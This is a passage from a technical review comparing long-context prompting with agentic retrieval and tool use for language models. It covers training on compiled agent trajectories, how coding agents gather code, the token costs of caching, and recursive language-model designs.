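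The 14-billion-parameter version of TRUST-SQL did slightly better on BIRD than other trained systems that always get the full schema (68.1% against 67.2% for the best of them), but worse on Spider (83.9% against 88.3%). On 135 harder questions from Spider 2.0, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 14.8%, about the same as the 15.6% that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored with the full schema. One version, trained by trial and error without first being shown examples, learned to request every table and column in the schema in its first step. It scored 59.9% on BIRD, against 64.9% for the version that was shown examples first.

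A schema also leaves out most of the values in a database. On 140 of Roy Choudhury and colleagues' clinical tasks, the competing systems often failed because a drug's or trial's name was spelled differently in the question and the table, so the query matched nothing. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed, since FD-SCoPE did no worse on 300 other questions when the researchers removed its check of names against the stored values.

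For the question about Hana, the schema would show that the table has a status column, but not whether the entries are "active", "Active" or "1". It might also not show that a customer can have two referrers. An agent could check this with a one-line query listing every customer with more than one active referrer. Here the query would return Gil and Cara, so the agent would know it needs a rule for choosing between referrers.

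## Training on agent records turned into long prompts, and what carries over

Most of the comparisons so far used models as their developers released them. But a model that misreads a long table might do better after training, and agents produce suitable training material as they work. The record of a successful run contains a question, the evidence needed to answer it and an answer known to be right. Several groups now turn such records into long prompts and train models to answer them without tools. They hope the models will learn to read long prompts better, and some hope that better reading will also make them better agents.

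### From a trajectory to a training prompt

The clearest example is Agent Context Compilation (ACC), by Su and colleagues, the source of the referral query with the missing step. It starts from the trajectories of agents that searched the web, repaired software or queried databases, and keeps only the runs that ended in a correct answer. Each one becomes a training example as follows:

1. Keep the question and the verified answer, and drop the agent's actions.
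2. Collect the evidence. For a web search, this is the full text of every page the agent opened. For a software repair, it is the files that the correct fix changes, and for a database question, the complete contents of every table the agent queried.
3. Add distractors, such as search results that the agent never opened or other files from the same repository. Database prompts get none, but most rows of a big table are irrelevant anyway.
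4. Shuffle the pieces and join them into one text of up to 128,000 tokens.
5. Train the model to write a chain of reasoning and the answer from this text, with no tools.

In one of their examples, the question is about a song on an album by a French metal band called Anorexia Nervosa. The agent's search also returned a page about treating eating disorders, which became a distractor. That page is much easier to dismiss than the look-alike documents that Lee and colleagues wrote. A software example comes from Qiskit, a quantum computing library. Preparing one kind of circuit took 0.8 seconds for 6 qubits and over 3,988 seconds for 24. The agent fixed this by editing two files, and the training prompt contains both, plus a file the agent never opened.

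All of this is selected context. An agent chose the pages and tables, and the correct fix itself determined which software files to include.

### Two training objectives

An ordinary way to train an agent is to have the model imitate successful trajectories. Suppose that an agent receives a question $q$, writes reasoning $r_t$ and an action $a_t$ at each step $t$, gets back an observation $o_t$, and at step $k$ writes its final reasoning and answer. Training then minimises

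$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{agent}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{k}\ \sum_{j \in r_t \cup a_t} \log P(x_j \mid \text{everything before } x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is a token that the agent wrote and $a_k$ is the answer. The sum is large when the model gives a low probability to what the successful agent wrote. The observations are part of "everything before $x_j$", but the sum skips them, so the model never has to predict them.

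ACC puts all the evidence into one context $C$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACC}} = -\sum_{j \in r \cup y} \log P(x_j \mid q, C, x_{<j})$$

where $r$ is a single chain of reasoning and $y$ is the answer.

Su and colleagues argue that ordinary agent training has a "supervision blind spot". Almost all the terms in the training loss concern the next action, so the model mainly learns from a page opened at step 3 what to do at step 4. They say the signal from the final answer weakens as it passes back through the steps in between.

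The last part of this argument doesn't hold for transformers. When a transformer writes the final answer, it can draw directly on any earlier position in the text, so the signal reaches every page without passing through the other steps. A sounder reason to expect ACC to help is that agents tend to note what they have learned after opening a page, and a model trained on the full record can learn to answer from those notes. ACC removes the notes, so the model has to answer from the pages.

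### What a strong model could answer without tools

The agents' records lacked written reasoning, so Su and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking answer the compiled prompts and kept the reasoning that led to correct answers. The share of prompts it answered correctly is itself useful evidence, because the same model received selected context for three kinds of task.

| Type of record | Needed material in the prompt | Correct without tools | Training examples |
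|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Pages the agent opened | Nearly 100% | 3,369 |
| Database | Every table the agent queried | About 50% | 3,065 |
| Software | Files the correct fix changes | About 10% | 4,368 |

The prompts always contained the right page, table or file, so finding it can't explain most of the difference. The remaining work differed by task. A search question requires only combining a few facts in order. A database question may require filtering and following many rows without error, and a software issue requires a working change to the code, which the model could not test.

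These rates leave out the hardest tasks, because agents had already solved every task included. DeepSeek may also have known some answers to the search questions, since Su and colleagues generated them from Wikipedia, which it has almost certainly seen in training. The 10% for software is probably too low as a measure of reasoning about code, because the printed patch is a diff with line numbers. That format probably also hurt the models tested by Rando and colleagues and by Raju and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on other issues when it could write search-and-replace blocks.

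The low pass rates also affected the training data. If the 3,065 database examples are the ones DeepSeek answered correctly, Su and colleagues must have started with about 6,000 and discarded the half that was hardest to read.

For software, 10% was too little, so they gave DeepSeek the correct patch along with the prompt and asked it to write reasoning that could have led there. They told it to describe searching for keywords, browsing the list of files and ruling out distractors, without revealing the patch too early. They kept every result. In the example they print, DeepSeek wrote that the fix "matches the ground-truth modification provided in the answer". About 40% of the 10,802 training examples therefore contain reasoning by a model that had already been given the solution, and some of it describes searches that never took place.

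### Large gains on some tests and small ones on others

Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open model with 30 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The table compares the trained model with a much larger one from the same family. In MRCR, the model must return one of several near-identical passages, and in GraphWalks it must follow links through a long list.

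| Test | Before training | After training | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | 50.2 | 68.3 | 67.5 |
| GraphWalks | 69.9 | 77.5 | 76.6 |
| LongBench v2 | 47.9 | 48.9 | 59.8 |
| HotpotQA | 87.0 | 88.5 | 90.0 |
| MuSiQue | 70.1 | 70.4 | 73.3 |

On MRCR and GraphWalks, the small model caught up with one that uses about seven times as many parameters per token. On LongBench v2, which uses the most realistic material, it answered about five more of the 503 questions correctly, closing less than a tenth of the gap between the two models. Its scores also barely changed on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the tests in this group most like the search questions in the training data, although there was little room to improve. The GraphWalks scores measure only precision, so they don't penalize a model for leaving nodes out and can't be compared with the F1 scores in Anthropic's system cards.

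The researchers also trained separate copies of the model on one kind of record at a time.

| Training data | MRCR | GraphWalks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 69.9 |
| Search records, ordinary agent training | 42.2 | 57.9 |
| Search records, compiled | 58.3 | 44.8 |
| Software records, compiled | 54.8 | 50.7 |
| Database records, compiled | 56.4 | 75.5 |
| All three, compiled | 68.3 | 77.5 |

Compiling the search records turned an 8-point loss on MRCR into an 8-point gain, which supports the case for ACC. On GraphWalks, however, the compiled search records lowered the score by twice as much as ordinary agent training did, and only the database records improved it. Su and colleagues suggest that training on tables teaches a model to follow links because rows refer to other rows, while web pages and source files are long continuous passages.

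Without distractors, the model trained on search records scored 3.3 points lower on MRCR but 13.7 points higher on GraphWalks. The model trained on the full mixture did best on both tests, even though nearly three quarters of the mixture came from search and software records. So the effect of a mixture is hard to predict from the effects of its parts.

Su and colleagues never ran the trained model as an agent. They also didn't test it on new compiled prompts, so it isn't known whether training on software records made it better at fixing bugs from a single prompt. In their tests, ACC improved scores on two synthetic reading tests and left general ability about the same, with gains of 2.5 points on science questions and 1.5 points on general-knowledge questions.

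### Training on puzzles and tables

Other groups build long prompts from scratch. *KeyChain* training hides the real question in a long collection of documents. The prompt gives the model a starting code, and a line somewhere in the documents links that code to a second one, which links to a third, and so on until the last code reveals the question. The model has to follow this chain and then answer from the documents. The prompt also contains chains that lead to other questions, so a model that follows the wrong chain can give a good answer to the wrong question.

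In *Beyond Reward Engineering*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used KeyChain as one of eight parts of a training mixture of 14,069 examples, none longer than 64,000 tokens. One example from another part includes the statement that Alice loves the texture of salmon, followed by the question of who enjoys eating fish, so matching words doesn't help. A third part consists of hard mathematics problems rewritten as stories, with their conditions scattered through unrelated documents. The team trained with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts each question several times and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely.

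The scores below are averages over seven long-context tests. The KeyChain column is for about 15,000 examples that an earlier project, LoongRL, released.

| Model | Before training | KeyChain examples | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.4 | 58.0 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.9 | 52.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.8 | 64.6 | 68.2 |

GraphWalks was the exception. Training on KeyChain, which also involves following links, changed the three models' GraphWalks scores by −0.9 to 0.0 points, and training on the mixture changed them by −1.3 to +1.8. If training on one chain-following task doesn't help with another, we can't assume that gains on reading tests will carry over to agent work.

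Xie and colleagues trained models on tables using a method called TableLong. A language model writes a question in plain English about some real tables, along with a SQL query that a database engine runs to get the answer. The model in training receives the tables as text and must find the answer by reading them. The researchers drop questions that this model always or never gets right. Their tables run to 32,000 tokens, though they trained the models within a 16,000-token limit.

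The training raised the average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on seven long-context tests from 40.1 to 48.4. Its score on Oolong, which requires counting across a whole prompt, rose from 39.4 to 51.4. With meaningless text in the cells and simpler questions, the average gain shrank to 1.7 points, so the models needed real questions about real data, not just practice with the layout. The newer Qwen3-32B gained 4.9 points on average but only 0.6 on LongBench v2 and 0.2 on MRCR.

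One of the seven tests is a version of BrowseComp, the set of obscure web questions, but the prompt already contains the documents and the model doesn't search. Xie and colleagues did not run any of their trained models as agents.

### Whether better readers make better agents

This training will probably help agents somewhat, because an agent's trajectory is itself a long text, and an agent that forgets what it found at step 5 will make mistakes at step 50. But even a clear improvement would not show that the model can do without exploration, because the improved agent would still be searching for information.

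To test for transfer, Xu and colleagues took AgentCPM-Explore, a version of Qwen3-4B that its developers had already trained as a web agent, and trained it for 50 more steps on their mixture. They then gave it a search engine, a page reader and a Python tool, and had it answer 127 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 100 from BrowseComp.

| Test and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
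| GAIA, solved in at least one of three attempts | 66.1% | 70.9% |
| GAIA, average | 49.6% | 54.9% |
| BrowseComp, solved in at least one of three attempts | 27.0% | 34.0% |
| BrowseComp, average | 17.3% | 19.7% |

The published headline gains, 4.8 points on GAIA and 7.0 on BrowseComp, are for three attempts and amount to six and seven more questions respectively. The average gain on BrowseComp was only 2.4 points. For six of the seven extra BrowseComp questions, three models together had given only one or two correct answers each in nine attempts, so luck could account for much of the difference. The GAIA result looks more reliable because the average gain was about as large as the headline gain.

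It is also unclear what the training improved, because no control received the same amount of reinforcement learning on short problems. The page reader used DeepSeek-V3.2 to summarise each web page, so the agent didn't read long pages itself, but it did have to keep track of a long record.

AgentCPM-Explore also did poorly on long prompts before the extra training. It averaged 45.6 on the seven long-context tests, against 53.4 for the Qwen model it was built on. On one of them, a set of questions about groups of documents, its score fell from 35.3 to 10.3. The extra training raised the average to 54.6. The agent may therefore have benefited because this training repaired damage from its agent training, and an agent that still handles long prompts well might gain less. Su and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since ordinary training on search trajectories also made their model worse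 at both reading tests. Xu and colleagues call their transfer study preliminary.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajLong*, report broader evidence from larger models. Like ACC, TrajLong turns agents' records into long prompts with questions, but the questions are new and train three skills separately:

- To train exact retrieval, a question asks for one passage among several on the same topic, or for what a particular read of a file returned.
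- To train combining evidence, a question needs facts from several steps, such as a count or a comparison.
- To train tracking changes, a question asks what a file looked like after a certain edit, or which edit removed a certain line.

ACC can't teach a model to track changes, because it shuffles the evidence and loses the order of events. An agent needs that order to know which version of a file is current. If it reads a file at step 4 and edits it at step 9, the copy from step 4 in its record is out of date, and relying on that copy may lead it to undo its own work.

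They trained base models with 14 and 30 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of this material, mixed with 30 billion tokens of ordinary text and code, and then fine-tuned them on agent and chat examples. On all 12 agent tests, which cover search, tool use and coding, the 14-billion-parameter versions that each specialised in one skill did better than a model that had only the fine-tuning.

That comparison favours TrajLong, because the model with only fine-tuning had 40 billion fewer tokens of training. In a fairer comparison, with the same number of tokens, a model trained on all three kinds of question beat models trained on the raw agent records, whether or not the training objective counted the tool results. So turning the records into questions seems to help, beyond the effect of training on more agent data.

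Peng and colleagues also examined whether gains in reading went along with gains on agent tasks. Across four training set-ups, improvement on one retrieval test correlated perfectly with improvement on a Chinese version of BrowseComp. If this is a rank correlation, four set-ups would fall into the same order by chance one time in 24, and having many pairs of tests to compare makes such a match more likely. The researchers rightly describe the result as exploratory.

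In the opposite direction, *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that a small model with a small context window, trained to work in a very simple harness, matched a frontier model with a million-token window on long-context tests. The model's training examples came from larger Claude models and did not include the test material, though the paper doesn't claim that the skill carries over to everything. This suggests that a model can pass some long-context tests by learning to work through a text in pieces with tools.

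### Reasoning without tools as a habit

Training a model to answer without tools might also teach it not to use them. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the model AgentCPM-Explore was built on, a tool for running code and trained it further on reasoning problems. The model did well from the start but hardly used the tool, and its average number of calls fell towards zero during training, even though the reward included a small bonus for each call.

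The model's habit of avoiding tools depended on the task, and it did use a search engine when a question needed knowledge it lacked. Avoiding a tool isn't always a mistake. The strongest models in the study thought for longer and made fewer calls, and more than 70% of their calls succeeded. Fine-tuning the model on records of tool use before the reinforcement learning restored the calls, but it still performed only about as well as a model that had never specialised in long reasoning.

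ACC's prompts resemble the conditions that produced this habit, because every example shows a model solving a search, software or database task by reasoning alone. Nobody has measured whether an ACC-trained model makes fewer tool calls in a harness. The missing agent test could easily include this count.

Results from a much larger model also suggest that tool use has to be trained directly. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch. An early version learned from difficult reasoning problems without tool use. After the same agent training, it did much worse on most agent tests than a Qwen base model with 35 billion parameters. Adding records of tool use to its earlier training closed much of the gap, and on some tests the new version matched or beat the Qwen model. The new version also improved more steadily and further during later reinforcement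 learning.

The two models differ in many ways besides tool data, so the gap to Qwen proves little, but the improvement from adding the data is good evidence. However, Yandex's experiment concerns reasoning, not reading long prompts. The final model fixed 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified issues as an agent, up from 31.0% before the stage that added reasoning and agent data. Because that stage added both, the result doesn't show how much the reasoning data contributed.

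The form of the training seems to matter as much as its content. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed a model a bug report, a patch and two nearly identical coding trajectories, and trained it to pick the trajectory that supported the patch. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, training on 1,000 such pairs raised the resolve rate of an 8-billion-parameter coding agent on SWE-bench Verified from 28.0% to 30.2%, or 11 more issues out of 500. When they instead used the same trajectories as ordinary examples, with the question and context as input and the answer as output, the resolve rate fell to as low as 0%. ACC uses a similar format for software. The two methods differ in other ways, such as the number of examples and ACC's shuffling, but the drop is a good reason to test ACC's effect on coding agents before relying on it.

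The same study found evidence that these results may not generalise to larger, or at least stronger, models. When asked to choose the correct one of two closely matched contexts, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were reliable, while Qwen models with 8 or 9 billion parameters were close to guessing. Small models may therefore gain from this kind of training because it teaches them something the leading models can already do.

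The evidence for transfer is strongest for web search, where it comes from models of 4, 14 and 30 billion parameters that had both agent training and long-context training. For software repair, the evidence is TrajLong's coding tests and the 11 extra issues. For databases, no one seems to have tested whether training a model to read long tables makes it better at exploring a database and writing queries. None of the experiments trained a frontier model, and none produced a model that read so well that it no longer needed to search.

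## How working agents use context, and what each approach costs

Coding agents in daily use still search for files, even though their models can read a million tokens at once. Researchers have started to log which code these agents open, how much of it matters and what the reading costs. The logs don't show whether a single long prompt would have led to the same fix, but they give a good idea of how much work it would have to replace.

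### Which code an agent looks at

*ContextBench* (2026) consists of 1,136 hard issues from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. Few agents had solved these issues, or their fixes touch scattered files. For each issue, experienced developers started from the accepted fix, traced the functions and classes it depends on, and marked the smallest set of code that seemed sufficient. GPT-5 received only the marked code and had five attempts at a fix. If every attempt failed the tests, two more developers marked the code independently, and the three agreed on a final version. The marked code averages four files and about 460 lines per issue.

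During a run, the harness logs the file and line range of each piece of code the agent opens. Before submitting its fix, the agent must also list the code it relied on. Recall and precision measure how well this list matches the marked code, so low recall can mean that the agent never found the code, or that it found it but left it off the list.

The table shows five harnesses, all running GPT-5 on the same 500 issues.

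| Harness | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent (shell commands only) | 68.2% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Agentless (fixed pipeline) | 60.9% | 35.2% | 46.1% | 31.8% | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent (special file commands) | 72.6% | 53.7% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands (special file commands) | 73.3% | 40.0% | 47.2% | 20.3% | 49.0% |
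| Prometheus (graph of the code) | 71.7% | 33.6% | 58.4% | 19.5% | 51.2% |

The simplest harness listed the largest share of the marked lines and far fewer irrelevant files than the others. GPT-5 evidently searches well with ordinary shell commands. *ContextBench* suggests that the more elaborate harnesses may be over-engineered.

Agentless has a higher line-level F1 than mini-SWE-agent (0.376 against 0.312), but the two figures don't seem comparable. The Agentless figure equals the F1 calculated from its average precision and average recall. The other harnesses' figures are lower than that calculation gives, which would be expected if F1 had been calculated for each issue and then averaged. Calculated from its average precision and recall, mini-SWE-agent's F1 would be 0.402.

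The shell-based agent ranked fourth of five in issues fixed, though Prometheus fixed only 20 more of the 500. The fix rates roughly follow file recall, not precision. Prometheus fixed the most issues even though two thirds of the files it listed were unmarked, so extra files may do less harm than missing ones. Five harnesses are too few to be sure.

Agents open little code. In mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 took about six steps of 119 lines each per issue, roughly 700 lines in all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 14 smaller steps, totaling about 430 lines, and fixed more issues (53.0%). At ten tokens a line, this is 4,000 to 7,000 tokens, while the trimmed repositories in SWE-bench Verified average 1.4 million. But agents also lose track of some code they have seen. GPT-5 and Claude omitted 18% and 20% of the marked code they had opened from their final lists, and Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted 43%.

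A long prompt might have prevented one failure. Django ignored a time-zone setting when a website used several databases. An OpenHands agent trying to fix this searched for a function name that occurs only in the MySQL code, and it repaired only MySQL. Its folder listing had included the SQLite and Oracle code, and it had reproduced the fault in SQLite. A prompt containing the whole repository would have included all three versions, though the model might still have edited only one.

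### What the makers of coding agents do

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop of gathering context, acting and checking the result. A session starts with the user's request, a file of standing instructions and some saved notes, and Claude searches for and opens project files as it needs them. When the context window is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary that keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code. The summary may omit detailed instructions from early in the session, so Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in the instructions file.

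Claude Code can also delegate work to sub-agents, so that their tool calls don't fill the main agent's context. In agent teams, an experimental feature, several sessions work in parallel, each with its own context window, and message one another. According to Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Antigravity have adopted delegated search too.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex for their own work. At a typical step, the model re-read about 119,000 tokens of earlier context, received 875 new ones and wrote 214. In one Claude step in ten, it re-read more than 467,000 tokens. Working agents therefore do use very long prompts, but they fill them gradually with what they have found. Only 4.5% of the Claude sessions needed their earlier context summarized, against 18.4% of the Codex sessions,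 where the context window was shorter.

Summaries can improve results as well as save space, at least in a small window. In *Context as a Tool*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 32-billion-parameter model with a 65,536-token context window. On SWE-bench Verified, the version without summaries fixed 49.8% of issues, one that summarised whenever its context passed a set length fixed 53.8%, and one that had learned to decide when to summarise fixed 57.6%. The version without summaries had to stop when its window was full, which may explain much of the gap. A model with a million-token window would rarely hit that limit.

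Some agents also use an index. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) describes one that combines vector search, keyword search and a graph of which functions call which. The agent can query it in plain English or ask for everything that calls a given function. But text search has done well against such systems in recent tests. In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026), an agent that navigates a graph of the code scored 59.5% at finding the code to change, 23.7 points below an agent that relies on text search. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) reports that vector search loses much of its lead over keyword search when the keyword search covers whole files instead of small chunks, and loses the rest when a language model adds likely code terms to the query.

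### Why makers' choices are weak evidence

These products show that searching on demand works well enough for people to pay for it, but they show much less about whether it beats a single prompt. A commercial agent has to work on any repository, including many that are far too large for a context window, so its makers need a search tool even if a single prompt would work better for small projects. They also have to keep the cost of each request down. Anthropic's documentation explains how Claude Code works but doesn't compare it with a prompt containing the whole repository.

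Adoption isn't a reliable sign of quality either. Delegated text search spread quickly, but it scored 19 points lower than an index when Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues tested both on questions about code.

The way companies build their agents is some evidence against a strong version of the claim that a long prompt can replace retrieval and tool use. Anthropic sells models with million-token windows and knows how its customers use them, and its coding agent still opens files one by one, even in small projects. But Anthropic would probably make the same choice if a single prompt could fix bugs just as well and only cost more.

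### How the cost of re-reading adds up

A language model keeps nothing in memory between turns, so the harness sends the whole conversation again each time. *Prompt caching* makes this cheaper. The provider stores the model's processing of the opening part of a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. For Claude and recent GPT models, Zhu and colleagues list cached text at a tenth of the normal price.

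Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of $P$ tokens and adds $g$ tokens per turn. Over $T$ turns, it reads

$$N = PT + g\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

tokens, of which $F = P + g(T-1)$ are new. If cached text costs a fraction $c$ of the normal price, the reading costs as much as $F + c(N-F)$ new tokens.

With $P = 5{,}000$, $g = 2{,}000$ and $T = 20$, the agent reads 480,000 tokens, of which 43,000 are new. At $c = 0.1$, they cost as much as 86,700 new tokens. Growth of 2,000 tokens per turn is realistic, since Zhu and colleagues measured averages of about 1,700 in Claude Code and 1,800 in Codex.

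The table applies the same formula to other cases, in units of one new token. For the single prompts, the last column assumes that the repository is already in the cache from an earlier question.

| Approach | No caching | Cached text at a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, 10 turns | 140,000 | 34,700 |
| Agent, 20 turns | 480,000 | 86,700 |
| Agent, 40 turns | 1,760,000 | 250,700 |
| One prompt, 1.4M-token repository | 1,400,000 | 140,000 |
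| One prompt, 130,000-token repository | 130,000 | 13,000 |

With caching, the first reading of the 1.4-million-token repository costs as much as an agent run of about 108 turns. Each later reading costs as much as a run of 28 turns. A 20-turn agent is therefore cheaper even when the repository is cached, but a 40-turn agent is not. (No current window from Anthropic or OpenAI could hold this repository anyway.)

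For a repository below about 867,000 tokens, one cached reading of the long prompt costs less than the 20-turn agent. At 500,000 tokens, the savings would cover the expensive first reading after about 13 questions. For that to happen, the questions must follow one another quickly, because the provider discards cached text after a while. The repository must also stay the same, because even a small edit near the start of the prompt forces the model to process everything after it again.

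The formula leaves out the model's own output, which made up 11% of the cost in Zhu and colleagues' sessions, and the 25% surcharge on Claude models for storing text in the cache. It also assumes that there are no cache misses. In the recorded sessions, 95.7% of the input came from the cache, and most misses followed a pause by the developer. A miss is much more expensive when the prompt contains a whole repository. Zhu and colleagues list a price of $5 per million tokens for Opus 4.6 to 4.8, so each miss with a million-token prompt costs $5.

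### Measured costs

Jiang and colleagues report average costs per issue of $0.25 for Agentless, $0.87 for the CodeAct agent and $2.60 for their long-prompt method. They estimate that caching would reduce the long prompt's cost to about $0.73, which seems to assume that cached text costs a quarter of the normal price. If it cost a tenth, the long prompt would cost around $0.35. But they point out that this saving is hard to achieve in practice because the issues in SWE-bench Verified come from slightly different versions of each repository.

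The long prompt thus cost three times as much as the agent, compared with 16 times in the 20-turn example. The gap is probably smaller mainly because CodeAct's runs were much longer than most of those that Raju and colleagues recorded. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, CodeAct's average trajectory of 77,700 tokens takes about 37 turns, and the model reads 1.5 million tokens in total, more than one reading of the average trimmed repository. With caching, this costs as much as reading about 221,000 new tokens.

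The ranking changes again when the cost of failed attempts is included. Assuming that all the costs are for Gemini 1.5 Pro, each issue fixed cost about $0.80 with Agentless, $1.90 with a cached long prompt, $4.60 with CodeAct, and $6.80 with an uncached long prompt. CodeAct's cost per fix is high largely because it fixed only 18.8% of issues with that model.

An agent's cost is also hard to predict. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used OpenHands to run eight models four times each on every SWE-bench Verified issue. Some runs used 30 times as many tokens as others on the same issue, although the most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per issue than GPT-5, so on average it read more text than a single prompt containing the average trimmed repository, though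 most of it was probably cached.

Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off as spending increased. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. A long prompt would avoid some of this repetition, and its input cost is known in advance.

In real use, costs vary even more. Requests in Zhu and colleagues' sessions cost $1.01 on average, with a median of $0.33. Re-reading cached text accounted for 59.5% of all spending.

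*Agentic Repository Mining* (Härtel, 2026) compared the two approaches on classification instead of repair. One task was to judge whether a repository was a serious software project or something like homework, and another was to judge whether a review comment discussed a security problem. In the single-prompt version, the model received material that Härtel had selected, such as a file listing and the project's introduction. The agent had to find its own evidence in the repository with shell commands.

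Agents and single prepared prompts were about equally accurate overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 83.6% with the prepared prompt and 87.8% as an agent on the repository task, and 55.2% and 56.1% on the task about individual lines of code. The agents cost between 1.2 and 3.2 times as much as the single prompt on average. Their cost hardly depended on the amount of material, while the cost of a single prompt rose in proportion to its length. Above about 30,000 tokens of prepared material, the cheaper of the two Claude agents cost less than the single prompt.

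The agents took about ten turns on average. For that many turns, the formula gives 34,700 tokens, close to the measured threshold. The match is partly luck, because Härtel's agents added less text per turn than the formula assumes but also made less use of the cache, and these differences offset each other. The single prompts also overflowed the context window in three to nine cases per model, which never happened with the agents.

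This threshold is for short tasks and doesn't apply to bug fixing. Agents run longer there, and the break-even point is higher. Hamilton and colleagues found a 26-fold difference in cost per question, which they call the "token tax", but they compared a long prompt with a single retrieval, not with an agent.

### When extra context raises the cost

*Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving an agent some of the relevant code at the start saves turns, using over 20,000 runs with seven open models. The package of retrieved code, about 14,000 tokens, contained the three functions that best matched the bug report, the locations of seven more, and related code. When the agent first edited a file, or at the eighth turn, the harness replaced the package with a list of locations.

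In the main experiments, agents with the package ran 18% to 34% fewer commands to read or search code. Random code of the same length made no difference, so the agents were responding to the package's content. The runs cost 33% to 42% more, with cached text billed at a tenth of the normal price. The resolve rate didn't measurably improve, and on 217 new issues from SWE-bench Verified it didn't change at all.

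The cost of keeping extra tokens in the prompt explains much of this. In the 20-turn example, 14,000 extra tokens that stay in the prompt add 40,600 to a cost of 86,700, so the agent would have to finish in 14 turns to break even. Most of the package was also of little use. Agents working without it never opened 80% of the code it contained, and they found another 7% within three commands. Supplying only the three best-matching functions, about 1,200 tokens, gave a third to a half of the full package's reduction in searching at almost no extra cost.

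Removing old context can raise the cost too, because it changes the prompt and so forces the model to process everything after the change again. If an agent deletes $B$ tokens, $S$ tokens follow the deletion and $R$ turns remain, the deletion pays only when

$$R\,c\,B > (1-c)\,S.$$

If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, deleting 1,000 tokens that have 5,000 after them saves money only if more than 45 turns remain. Yang and colleagues hid all but the last ten tool results at every turn. For the two models in their main test, this cut costs by 19% and 25% without a caching discount, but raised them by 116% and 87% when cached text cost a tenth of the normal price. Claude Code summarises only when the context is near its limit, which avoids changing earlier text at every turn, though Anthropic doesn't give that as the reason.

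Retrieval did help when the task was only to locate the code to change. The agents usually named one or two places, so Yang and colleagues added the retriever's ranked list after the agent's answer, a step that uses no tokens. On 184 tasks, function-level Acc@10 rose from 0.386 to 0.538. Two other models gained 14 and 20 points. Part of the gain comes from filling the empty places on a list of ten, since adding functions the agent had seen during its run also raised the score, by 9 to 14 points.

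These results come from open models with reasoning mostly switched off, and from adding context to an agent that works for many turns. Extra text in a single prompt adds to the cost only once, so the study doesn't show that a single long prompt costs more than an agent.

### Waiting time

The classification study gives the only direct speed comparison. Härtel's agents took 21 to 29 seconds per item, while the single prompts took two to six seconds. Those prompts held only 5,000 to 8,000 tokens on average, so a model reading a whole repository for the first time would take longer.

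In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, a request took 4.3 minutes on average, with a median of 38 seconds. Tools took up about 60% of the time and the model about 40%. Replacing the agent with a single prompt would remove the tool time, but some of that time is spent running commands such as tests, which a single prompt can't do.

The model also writes somewhat more slowly as its context grows. Claude's typical speed stayed near 50 tokens a second over most of its context range and dropped to about 43 at 740,000 tokens. Codex slowed from about 43 tokens a second with short contexts to 29 at 185,000. Nearly all of that context was already in the cache, so these figures don't include the time a model needs to process a new million-token prompt.

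## Designs that combine long prompts with tools

In the two-model repair method of Jiang and colleagues, Gemini searched a whole repository by reading it in one long prompt, then picked six files for Claude. Newer designs instead give the model access to the whole text but require it to use tools to read it. Researchers can use these designs to test whether a model that already has all the material still does better when it explores that material step by step.

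### A long text stored as a variable

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, in *Recursive Language Models* (2025), described the best-known of these designs, which they first posted in December 2025. A *recursive language model* is an ordinary language model inside a small program. The program stores the long text as a variable in a Python session and tells the model how long the text is and how to reach it. The model writes code to print, search or cut up the text. The session also includes a function that sends a piece of text and an instruction to a language model and returns its answer, so the code can call a model hundreds of times in a loop. The program cuts off long printouts, which keeps the main model's own context short. (Yang, Srebro and Li's theorem about recursion concerns an idealised version with calls nested to any depth.)

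One of the published runs answers a question from Oolong, the test in which answers depend on nearly every entry. The text contains 3,182 general-knowledge questions, one per line, such as "What is a tonne?". Each belongs to one of six categories, but the text doesn't give the labels. The task is to say whether questions about descriptions and abstract concepts are more common than, less common than or as common as questions with a numeric answer.

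The model, Qwen3-Coder, first printed the opening lines to see how the text was laid out, then split the text into lines. No keyword search can sort the questions, so it wrote a function that asks a language model for each question's category. It tested the function and ran it in a loop. In simplified form, the loop looks like this:

```python
description = numeric = 0
for i in range(0, len(questions), 30):
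    batch = "\n".join(questions[i:i + 30])
    answer = ask_model("Give the category of each question:\n" + batch)
    for label in answer.split("\n"):
        description += (label == "description and abstract concept")
        numeric += (label == "numeric value")
print(description, numeric)
```

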